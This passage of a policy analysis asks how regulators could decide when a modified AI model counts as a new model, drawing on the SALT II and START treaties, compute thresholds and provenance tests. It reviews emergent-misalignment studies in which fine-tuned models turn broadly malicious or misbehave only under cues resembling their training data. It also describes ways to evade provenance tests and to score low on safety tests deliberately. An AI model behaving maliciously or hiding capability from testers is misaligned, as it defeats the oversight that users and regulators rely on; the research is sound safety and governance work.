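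The same amount of compute can also produce very different gains in capability. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others that expressed improvements as "compute-equivalent gains", meaning the extra training compute needed to raise a model's test score by the same amount. Most of the techniques in the study were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. By comparison, a modifier that just reaches the EU's one-third threshold has increased total compute by a factor of 1.33.

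These gains applied to particular tests, so a model that improved on one test as if it had five times the compute might not have improved at all on another. The study also predates the large sums that developers now spend on reinforcement learning. Still, its results show that a small share of compute does not always produce a small change.

A lot of compute can also change a model's behavior very little. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two models from scratch on the same data, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. After 18 billion tokens, the two models' next-token predictions were closer to each other than Llama 2's were to those of four models fine-tuned from it. (Llama 2 is a model family Meta released in 2023.) The comparison is rough because the two new models were still early in their training,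 but repeating the whole training run produced a model that behaved much like the first.

Williams and colleagues compare many other criteria, most of which are easier to measure than risk itself. These are the main ones, with their reasons for and against:

| Criterion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the modification | easy to measure | misses cheap changes; developers can stop just below the threshold |
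| Amount of fine-tuning data | easy to measure; more precise than the type of change | misses small harmful datasets and changes made without fine-tuning |
| Type of data, such as data on biological weapons | targets some risks directly | hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Type of change, such as altering safety features | easy to measure; a fairly good sign of some risks | ignores the size of the change; new techniques may escape it |
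| Compute or size of the original model | larger models are generally more capable | does not reflect the modification |
| Improvement in capability | likely a good sign of some risks | needs testing, and only after the change |
| Compute-equivalent gain | reduces improvement to one number | hard to measure and interpret |
| Higher cost of running the model | likely a good sign of some risks | applies only to some changes |
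| Size of the modifying company | easy to measure | a poor sign of risk |

A developer can check most of the criteria most closely connected to risk only after changing the model. A new missile also had to be built before a government could measure it, but missiles took years to develop, whereas a developer can fine-tune a model in an afternoon.

### Architecture, size and distance between weights

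A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. Like the number of stages in a missile, it is easy to state, and ordinary updates don't change it. A rule based on architecture would therefore treat almost every fine-tuned model as the old model.

Architecture is also poor evidence of origin. Zhu and colleagues examined 21 models with the same seven-billion-parameter architecture. Developers had trained six of them separately from scratch and derived the rest from those six, so 141 of the 210 pairs were unrelated. Related models can also differ in architecture. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues could identify which layers of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from. Under a rule that compared parameter counts, the smaller model would have counted as new.

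Measuring the distance between two sets of weights seems closer to measuring a missile's length. You subtract each old weight from the corresponding new one and combine the differences into a single number. But this number can be large even when nothing important has changed. Each layer contains many hidden units, small components that each carry out part of the calculation, and their order is arbitrary. If a developer reorders the units and keeps each one's connections intact, the model will give exactly the same answers even though most weights are in different places.

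A tiny change in the weights can also greatly change how a model behaves. The smallest kind of adapter, an add-on that adjusts one table of weights, needs 10,000 numbers for a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. That is less than a ten-thousandth of 1 percent of the weights in a 14-billion-parameter model. Researchers have used adapters of this kind to make a model broadly malicious.

### Tests of capability

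Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed two ways to compare what the original and modified models can do. In the first, a tester gives each model a level in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the changes. The total is 2 whether a model gains half a level in every domain or two levels in one domain and none in the others. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single change because successive updates in the same direction add up. With a fixed baseline like SALT II's, many small steps count as much as one large one.

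The second method compares answers to individual questions. Two models that each get 70 out of 100 questions right may have as few as 40 correct answers in common, so models with the same overall score can be quite different. The measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for the agreement expected between independent models. It also corrects for the fact that two good models often agree simply because both are right.

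They favor the four-domain profile for general-purpose models because it depends less on the choice of questions. This makes sense for deciding whether a model has changed overall, but less so for deciding whether it has become dangerous. If a model improved only at designing pathogens, its profile might barely change. They also point out that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same.

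The study sets no threshold for either method, treating that as a policy choice. The European Commission (2025) released it that October in a series that it said had informed its guidelines on general-purpose models, but the guidelines use compute as their indicator. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that proxies like compute cost less than testing, but they want experiments to establish how well each one predicts a change in behavior. They expect the answer to differ between fine-tuning methods, and between adding a skill and the much easier task of removing one.

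Anyone with access to a model can measure its capability scores by asking it questions, but outsiders can't observe compute this way. Capability scores are also easier to manipulate than a missile's dimensions. A developer who knows the test questions can train on them and raise the score without making the model better at anything else.

### Small datasets, broad changes

The strongest evidence against judging a change by its size comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, the tendency of some models to become broadly malicious after training on one narrow kind of bad behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. Unlike versions trained on secure code, the resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that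 had nothing to do with programming.

If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the dataset would have 3 million tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have seen five million times as much data in its original training.

The rate of malicious answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20 percent on eight questions that the original researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how the model behaved in general.

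This is a different kind of measurement error from the one in missile monitoring. A tester needs about 2,200 answers to estimate a 6 percent rate to within one percentage point, and those are easy to collect. But collecting more answers doesn't help the tester decide which questions to ask.

OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers. Bad advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is only a score and contains much less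 information than a written example, but the training still made the model misaligned in many of the fields they tried.

Later studies reproduced the effect, but only in some models. Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a decline in all four large models it covers, including GPT-4.1 and the newer Qwen3.5. But size is not the only factor. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent.

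The same dataset and method can therefore change one model greatly and another very little. Measures of the training alone, such as compute or the number of examples, could not distinguish the two cases.

Misalignment can also depend on when training stops. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the skill of writing insecure code after 8 of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment. The remaining 32 steps used four-fifths of the compute and added little skill, but made the model misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping training early. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual pattern, in which misalignment generally increased as the model fitted the narrow data more closely. They also produced misalignment by training on real answers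 from an online chemistry forum, including the most popular ones, though the most unpopular answers caused more of it.

### Safety behavior that depends on the question

Developers can apparently reverse the damage with just as little training. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Because so little training can change this rate in either direction, it is a poor basis for a lasting classification.

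The model may also still be misaligned in situations the test does not cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to write their answers inside a Python template, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25 percent for GPT-4o and 43 percent for GPT-4.1. Models first trained on insecure code could still misbehave in response to such cues after training on 10,000 harmless examples, many more than Wang and colleagues had needed to make a model look safe.

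An inspector with access to the inside of a model might learn more than one who could only test it from outside. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, and found one associated with toxic characters in fiction and elsewhere. This pattern became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. It also distinguished all the misaligned models in their main comparison from the others. Like telemetry from a missile, these internal readings show what an outside view misses. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehavior they were looking for.

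A model can also become less safe without any sign of malice. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning reduced how often a model recommended urgent medical care, from 29.0 to 10.8 percent. The paper notes that the EU's definition of a substantial modification to an AI system has no numerical threshold, so one cannot tell from this drop alone whether the system needs a new assessment.

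### Tools and the software around the model

A company can make a model more capable without training it, by giving it a web browser, writing better instructions, or adding software that divides a long job among several copies. Pacchiardi and colleagues count these as changes to the system around the model, because the weights stay the same. Several of the large gains in Davidson's study came from such changes.

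The danger to the public depends on the whole system, so a rule based only on a model's weights would miss it. The surrounding software can greatly change a model's behavior while leaving its stored weights the same. In the activation-steering experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, researchers adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran and reduced the misaligned share of its answers from 40.7 percent to between 20 and 25 percent.

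Such changes are also difficult to count. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that build up a memory across sessions or find new ways to combine their tools. Their behavior can drift without an update from the developer. SALT II and START never had to deal with anything similar, because a missile in a silo does not become a different missile through use.

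### Testing descent from the weights

Researchers can often tell with great confidence whether one model descends from another, which is a narrower question than whether it has changed. The method of Zhu and colleagues relies on the random numbers that a model starts with. Because of them, a hidden unit in one model has no special relationship to the unit in the same position in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but normally leaves them in their original order.

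The test takes each unit in the first model and finds its closest match in the second. If the second is a fine-tuned copy, each unit will usually match the one in the same position. If the models are unrelated, the matches will be in random order. With ten units, the chance of getting the right order by luck is one in 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands of units. The test then combines the results from all the layers.

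It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs of models. It also recognized Llemma, a mathematics model separated from Llama 2 by two rounds of fine-tuning that used 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 percent as many as Llama 2's own training. A model can therefore be retrained on more than a third as many tokens as its original training used and still show clear evidence of its origin. The test also correctly found that the two models Zhu and colleagues had trained separately on the same data were unrelated.

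Simply comparing the models' outputs did not work. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to the first Llama, which was trained separately, than to Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2.

Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat the simple version of the test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which matches the units twice, using two sets of weights that have to be shuffled together, and checks whether the two matches agree. It still worked after they had replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. Unlike the simple version, it has no mathematical guarantee on its error rate, although it behaved as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs.

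Distillation is a more basic limit on these tests. A distilled model can start from new random weights, and the tests then count it as independent, however much it learned from the original. Zhu and colleagues chose this definition of independence deliberately, but a regulator worried about copied abilities would need a different one.

The tests have already helped with a real dispute. In early 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-70B online, and people argued about whether it was a leaked model from the French company Mistral or a version of Llama 2. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said it was both, an early Mistral model that the company had retrained from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the connection from the weights. The probability of such a close match between unrelated models was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for their software to represent. For two other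 models with the same architecture, this probability was above 50 percent, so there was no sign that either came from Llama 2.

The weights could not have shown who did the retraining. This kind of test also can't show which of two related models came first, since both might descend from a third. In this case, Llama 2's release date made the order clear.

### Testing descent by asking questions

Most leading companies keep their models' weights secret, so an outsider can only send the models questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) introduces a test for this situation. The test's name comes from the method scholars use to work out how manuscripts are related from the variants that copyists passed on.

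The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model confidently gives the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered. The questions are also chosen so that an unrelated model will usually answer differently. A descendant tends to repeat the original's mistakes. In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so for 10, about as many as guessing among four options would produce.

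On 770 pairs of models, the test found 87.8 percent of the related pairs while wrongly linking 1 percent of the unrelated ones. Four older methods found only 7 to 19 percent at the same false-positive rate. The gap was partly due to many of the comparisons sending questions to the two models in different formats. When both models received questions in the same plain format, the best older method found 82 percent and the new test found 90 percent.

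A false-positive rate of 1 percent is still high for a regulator screening many models. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models descend from a protected original. The test would flag about nine of them, but also about ten unrelated models, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the result as the only basis for enforcement. They did not try the test against a developer trying to evade it, for example by recognizing the questions or training the model to answer them differently.

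Two other methods give stronger guarantees. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on examples seen late in training leaving stronger traces than earlier ones. The tester checks whether a suspect model's answers, or just text it has written, correlate with the order of the original model's training data. This provably limits false accusations, but the test requires a record of that order. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) would suit an investigator with several possible ancestors in mind. It removes the unlikely ones while keeping the chance of dropping a true ancestor below a chosen limit.

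### Origin and danger

Comparing models' weights gives the best evidence of a model's origin, such as whether a company built it on somebody else's model. This comparison is more reliable than any estimate of a Soviet missile's throw-weight was. If the weights are secret, tests that put questions to the models can justify a closer look but not a penalty. Architecture and parameter count add little evidence of origin.

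To judge whether a model is dangerous, a regulator needs to test the capabilities and safety behavior of the complete system, including its tools, using questions that resemble the data from its latest training. Training compute can help the regulator decide which models to test first, but a low figure doesn't show that a model is safe to leave untested, because training on a few thousand examples is sometimes enough to change a model's behavior.

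SALT II could use one list of features to judge both a missile's identity and what it could carry, because its size was evidence of both. In AI, a model's origin is not a reliable guide to its behavior. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, any test of descent would still have identified it as the same model, but it was much less safe. The two models that Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch had separate origins but behaved almost alike.

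## What would a new-type rule for AI models look like, and how could it fail?

A workable rule would require comparing each release of a model with a stored version that had passed a full safety assessment. It would require adding up all the training compute used since that version and retesting the model's dangerous capabilities and safety behavior, because harmful changes can take little compute. The rule would work best on large developers who report what they do. It would do little about someone who downloads a model and secretly removes its safety training.

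Suppose a regulator requires a full assessment before a developer releases a new model, but only a short set of tests for a modified one. Developers will prefer the short tests, so the rule, like SALT II, has to make it hard for a changed model to count as modified rather than new.

### The baseline

START's growing list of declared types suits AI better than SALT II's fixed date, because a model from 2024 would be a poor baseline for one released in 2028. The baseline could instead be the last version that passed a full assessment, and smaller updates would not change it.

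A developer can keep an exact copy of an old model's weights and give the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one weight does. Years later, the regulator can ask for a new test of the old version and use the hash to confirm that the file is the same. The Americans had no comparable way to go back and measure the SS-13.

Merged models need their own rule. A developer can average the weights of two related models, which takes almost no compute but brings in much of what the second model learned. SALT II left a similar gap because it did not specify which old missile a new one had to resemble. A rule for merged models could let the developer choose either parent as the baseline but require them to count the other parent's separate training as added compute.

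### Features and thresholds

As in both treaties, a large enough change in any one feature makes a model a new type. The two compute percentages in the table come from existing work, and the other thresholds are illustrative.

| Feature | Variant: notice and short tests | New model: full assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | none | training from new random weights |
| Total compute added since the baseline | more than 15% of the baseline's compute | more than one third |
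| Number of parameters | any reduction | an increase of more than 10% |
| Dangerous capabilities | a rise larger than the measurement error | a rise to the next danger level |
| Safety behavior | a drop larger than the measurement error | a drop below a set minimum |
| Tools and computation per answer | any new tool or higher limit | depends on the test scores |

The one-third threshold comes from the European Commission, which applies it to downstream modifiers. Here it also applies to original developers. The 15 percent threshold comes from Pistillo and Villalobos, who derived it from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Random variation in that error was about 1 percent in the data they used, so they treated a 2 percent reduction as the smallest reliable improvement. Under their formula, that reduction takes 14.4 percent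 more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144), which they rounded up to 15 percent. The threshold is therefore based on the smallest improvement that can be measured reliably, which may be much larger or smaller than the smallest dangerous one.

Thresholds for test scores also have to allow for error, as New START's 3 percent did for inspectors' measurements. Suppose two equally good models each answer a different random set of 1,000 questions and get about half of them right. Their scores will differ by more than 4.4 percentage points about one time in twenty, so a 2-point threshold would often classify an unchanged model as a variant.

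The danger levels should be absolute, such as being able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If the rule only compared each version with the last one assessed, a model could become dangerous through a series of small, acceptable gains.

Customers may use the same model with different tools, so a rule could give every copy the highest score the model reached with any tools its developer offered. SALT II treated launchers similarly. Under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, if one launcher had been developed and tested for missiles with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher.

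A developer might also test a model halfheartedly to get a low score. START addressed this problem for missiles by requiring flight tests of a new type to show at least its maximum throw-weight, as calculated from physics. A regulator can require developers to use the best prompts and tools they have. But no formula gives a model's maximum capability, so nobody can be sure that a low score reflects the model rather than weak testing.

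### Five updates of 30 percent

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and then updates it five times, each time adding 30 percent of the compute used so far. The table shows the added compute under three counting methods.

| Update | Total compute | Added since the previous version | Added since the original | Added since the last version declared new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 30% | 30% |
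| 2 | 1.69 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 69% | 69% (new) |
| 3 | 2.20 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 120% | 30% |
| 4 | 2.86 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 186% | 69% (new) |
| 5 | 3.71 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 271% | 30% |

If the regulator compares each version only with the previous one, no update crosses the one-third threshold, even though the total reaches 3.7 times the original. If it always compares with the original, as in SALT II, the second update and every later one cross the threshold. START's method, shown in the last column, requires a full assessment after the second and fourth updates and treats the other three as variants.

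Besides fixing the baseline, the rule would have to count the total compute added over all rounds of retraining. A missile's length reflects every earlier change, so one measurement captures them all, but each round of training adds a separate amount of compute that has to be summed with the others. If the rule compared each round separately with the original, a developer could add 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30 percent of the original training compute, any number of times without crossing the threshold.

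Adding up changes means that a trivial update can trigger a full assessment, if it brings the total from 33 to 34 percent. This does little harm, because the assessment covers all changes since the baseline. A developer who expects to cross the threshold at a bad time could also schedule the assessment earlier and restart the count.

### Permitted changes

SALT II let a missile become more than 5 percent lighter if the government had removed reentry vehicles or decoys. The obvious equivalents for AI would be exceptions for safety fixes and for smaller versions of a model, such as a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer digits. Without an exception for safety fixes, a developer who discovered a dangerous flaw might have to leave it in place while waiting for an assessment.

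The exception could let developers release an urgent fix immediately and run the short tests within, say, two weeks. It would lapse if any dangerous capability had increased or if safety behavior had worsened in areas the fix was not meant to change. Unlike an observer applying SALT II's exception, a regulator would not have to find out why the two versions differ, because it can compare them directly. But the comparison can miss bad behavior that appears only in unusual contexts.

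A smaller version may also be more dangerous than its scores suggest. If people run it on their own laptops, the developer can no longer see what they ask it or cut them off. The exception should therefore cover only copies the developer still controls.

### Notice and disputes

SALT II required each government to notify the other of the first launch of its new type and of the launch that fixed its measurements. An AI developer could give notice before any training that would push the total compute past a threshold, which is feasible because developers budget compute for large runs in advance. A second notice would have to come before release, because a missile takes years to deploy, but people can copy a model's weights around the world within hours of their publication, and nobody can recall them.

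Within one country, a regulator can settle disputes itself, subject to the courts. Under a treaty, both sides would have to agree, as in the SALT and START commissions, so it matters what happens until they do. START, for example, gave missiles with a fundamentally new front section a provisional warhead count until the commission decided.

If governments dispute whether an AI model is new, it is safer to treat it as new provisionally. A rival government could abuse this rule by disputing every release, so the provisional status should end after a set period unless the rival produces test results or other evidence.

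### Loopholes in counting compute

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to make a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. They focus on the EU's threshold and the one in the 2023 American executive order, but the same techniques would weaken any rule based on training compute.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
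| Fine-tuning | extra general training that the law may not count | no estimate | count fine-tuning once it totals more than 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse, including distillation | a new model learns from an older one | up to about tenfold | cover the new model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expansion | the developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains them | 20 to 76% | lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth of its usual level |
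| More computation per answer | the finished model works longer on each request | about a hundredfold, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | convert the extra computation into training compute and add it |

The rules would ignore fine-tuning that uses less than 15 percent of the operations used in the original training, because there is so much of it. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than a million models, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama. Developers could not avoid the limit by splitting fine-tuning into smaller rounds, since it applies to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". There would still be a small gap, because a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with 14 percent more would have a total of 1.03 × 10²⁶ without counting as above 10²⁶.

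Reuse is harder to deal with. A developer could train a large model, never release it, and sell only a smaller one distilled from it. Covering every model distilled from a covered one would solve this in principle, but the regulator would have to know about models that the developer keeps to itself. Lowering the threshold tenfold avoids that problem but is crude. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, which is only a 2.5-fold reduction.

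Under the draft rule, a student trained from new random weights is always a new model. But a law limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might not cover the student, so developers would have to disclose which models they had used as teachers. Expanding an existing model is easier to deal with, because the draft rule treats a model with a large increase in parameters as new.

Computation per answer doesn't fit a rule about models because it isn't a fixed property of a model. Under the proposed conversion, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would count as a 10²⁶ model if it used a thousand times the normal computation on each answer. Anyone running a downloaded model can choose to use that much, so the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the expense may limit the problem. They also warn that the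 savings in training computation are larger in mathematics and programming, where regulators might have to watch hundreds of smaller models.

### Treaties that limit post-training

Proposals for international limits on AI mostly focus on the total compute used in training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a critical threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The thresholds for their bans range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and only one proposal sets a separate numerical threshold for banning post-training.

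That proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has three thresholds, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats unchanged:

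- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP are illegal.
- All training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal.

The draft also counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. A developer therefore could not resume pre-training an old model and claim the higher limit. The treaty's effective date would separate existing models from later ones, as May 1, 1979, did for missiles in SALT II.

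Scher and colleagues write that 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so governments could not stop people from using them but could still prevent large modifications. The limit of 10²³ FLOP is 2.5 percent of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, and 0.1 percent of the compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Unlike the EU's one-third threshold, this limit is the same for models of every size, which makes sense for a treaty meant to stop the most capable models from improving.

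MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities, but its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. Developers can estimate the compute before they start training, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips. The draft agreement would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under supervision. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

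The limits apply to each run, so a developer could get around them with successive updates. With 16 unsupervised chips, it could post-train a model eleven times with 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP each. The total would pass 10²³ in about eleven weeks without any run large enough to need approval. Inspectors could argue that the eleven runs were really one, but the draft does not settle this. Adding Pistillo and Villalobos's phrase "in the aggregate" to the draft would make clear that the runs count together.

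The numbers are also guesses, as MIRI admits, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, so after two years a developer could achieve with 10²³ FLOP what previously took 9 × 10²³. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea.

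They accept other drawbacks too, including lost benefits from better AI and some risk that governments would abuse the monitoring. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks, and that an unrestrained race could concentrate power even more. The argument depends heavily on that probability, since a government that puts the risk at one in 10,000 has much less reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centers.

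The procedure for disputes has the same weakness as the SALT commission. A government must answer a concern within five days, but inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of every member of an executive council. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. But both countries would also keep inspectors at declared sites and use their own intelligence services.

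Scher and colleagues draw on START for telemetry, declarations and inspections, but they don't use its definition of a new type. Pistillo and Villalobos don't use that definition either. Williams and colleagues looked for precedents in other industries and chose generic drugs, modified aircraft, and chemicals and food.

The United States and China were still far from any such treaty in late 2026. In September, Axios reported that they would set up talks on AI and a channel for incidents (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

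### Three cases

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, then releases an update that adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning, or 5 percent. By compute alone, the update is neither a new model nor a variant. If it is better at finding flaws in software, it counts as a variant, or as a new model if it reaches the next danger level. If the laboratory keeps releasing updates of this size, the total added compute makes the model a variant at the fourth update, at 20 percent, and a new model at the seventh, at 35 percent.

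The draft rule works fairly well in this case as long as the tests cover what has changed. It works poorly if the laboratory instead spends 4 × 10²⁵ operations making the model more pleasant to talk to, because the model would count as new and need a full assessment even though it might be no more dangerous than before.

In the second case, someone downloads a model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 3 million tokens to remove its safety training. This takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, thousands of times less than the amount at which MIRI's draft requires approval. A rule based on compute and parameter count would wrongly treat the model as unchanged. The safety tests would detect the change, but somebody has to run them, and a person who wants a model without safeguards is unlikely to report it.

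Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to put some of the responsibility on the original developer. They suggest requiring safeguards and limiting the modifications that others can make. Regulators could go further by adapting START's forty percent rule, which counted warheads that a missile had room for even if it had never carried them. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, they could require it to assess the model as if someone had already removed the safety training. Regulators would then not need to find every modified copy.

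This solution is limited because the original developer cannot foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues also worry that developers would become too restrictive, and that a regulator with no power over modifiers could not intervene when the original safeguards failed. They would keep direct rules for modifiers in reserve. The safety tests can also produce false alarms. For example, a hospital might train a model to answer drug-dose questions it used to refuse, and the draft rule could treat the result as a new model even if only doctors used it.

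In the third case, a company takes another developer's 10²⁶-operation model and continues its training with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is 40 percent of the compute used to train the original, so the model counts as new and the company has to assess it. The European rule gives the same result. MIRI's draft would make the training illegal because it uses 400 times the limit for post-training. If the company denied using the original, a comparison of the weights would probably show that it had.

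The rule works less well when several companies share the work. If one company adds 20 percent of a model's original compute and publishes the result, and a second adds another 20 percent, the second crosses the threshold even though it did only half of the added training. It may not know how much the first one added. Published weights would need to come with a running total of compute, and a company that left its own training out of the total would make the next company responsible for that compute. The rule also doesn't account for the purpose of the training. Teaching a model ten more languages could take 40 percent more compute and add little danger.

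### Assessing every release by capability

A new-type rule works poorly in these cases, which suggests dropping the question of whether a model is new. A regulator could instead require developers to test every release and base their duties on the results. The two sides would not have to argue over 33 versus 34 percent, and a small change that made a model dangerous would count as much as a large one. New START is a precedent, because once the treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile, it mattered much less whether the missile was a new type.

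MIRI objects that a test comes after training. This objection is decisive for a treaty meant to prevent certain models from existing, because such a treaty needs a limit that applies before training. It is weaker for a law about releases, because a developer can test a finished model before anyone outside the company uses it. Even then, the company may already be using the model internally, or a thief may have copied it.

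The more practical problem is that a thorough assessment can take weeks, and neither developers nor regulators could repeat one for every minor update or for each of the tens of thousands of modified Llamas. They would need a quick way to decide which releases need the full set of tests and whether last month's results still apply to this month's model. Both decisions depend on how much the model has changed since they last tested it, which is what a new-type rule measures.

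Tests also can't show who is responsible. If someone uses a modified model to commit a crime, a court may need to know whose model it was and who changed it last. The regulator would therefore still need a record of each model's baseline and later training, even if it approved releases based only on test results.
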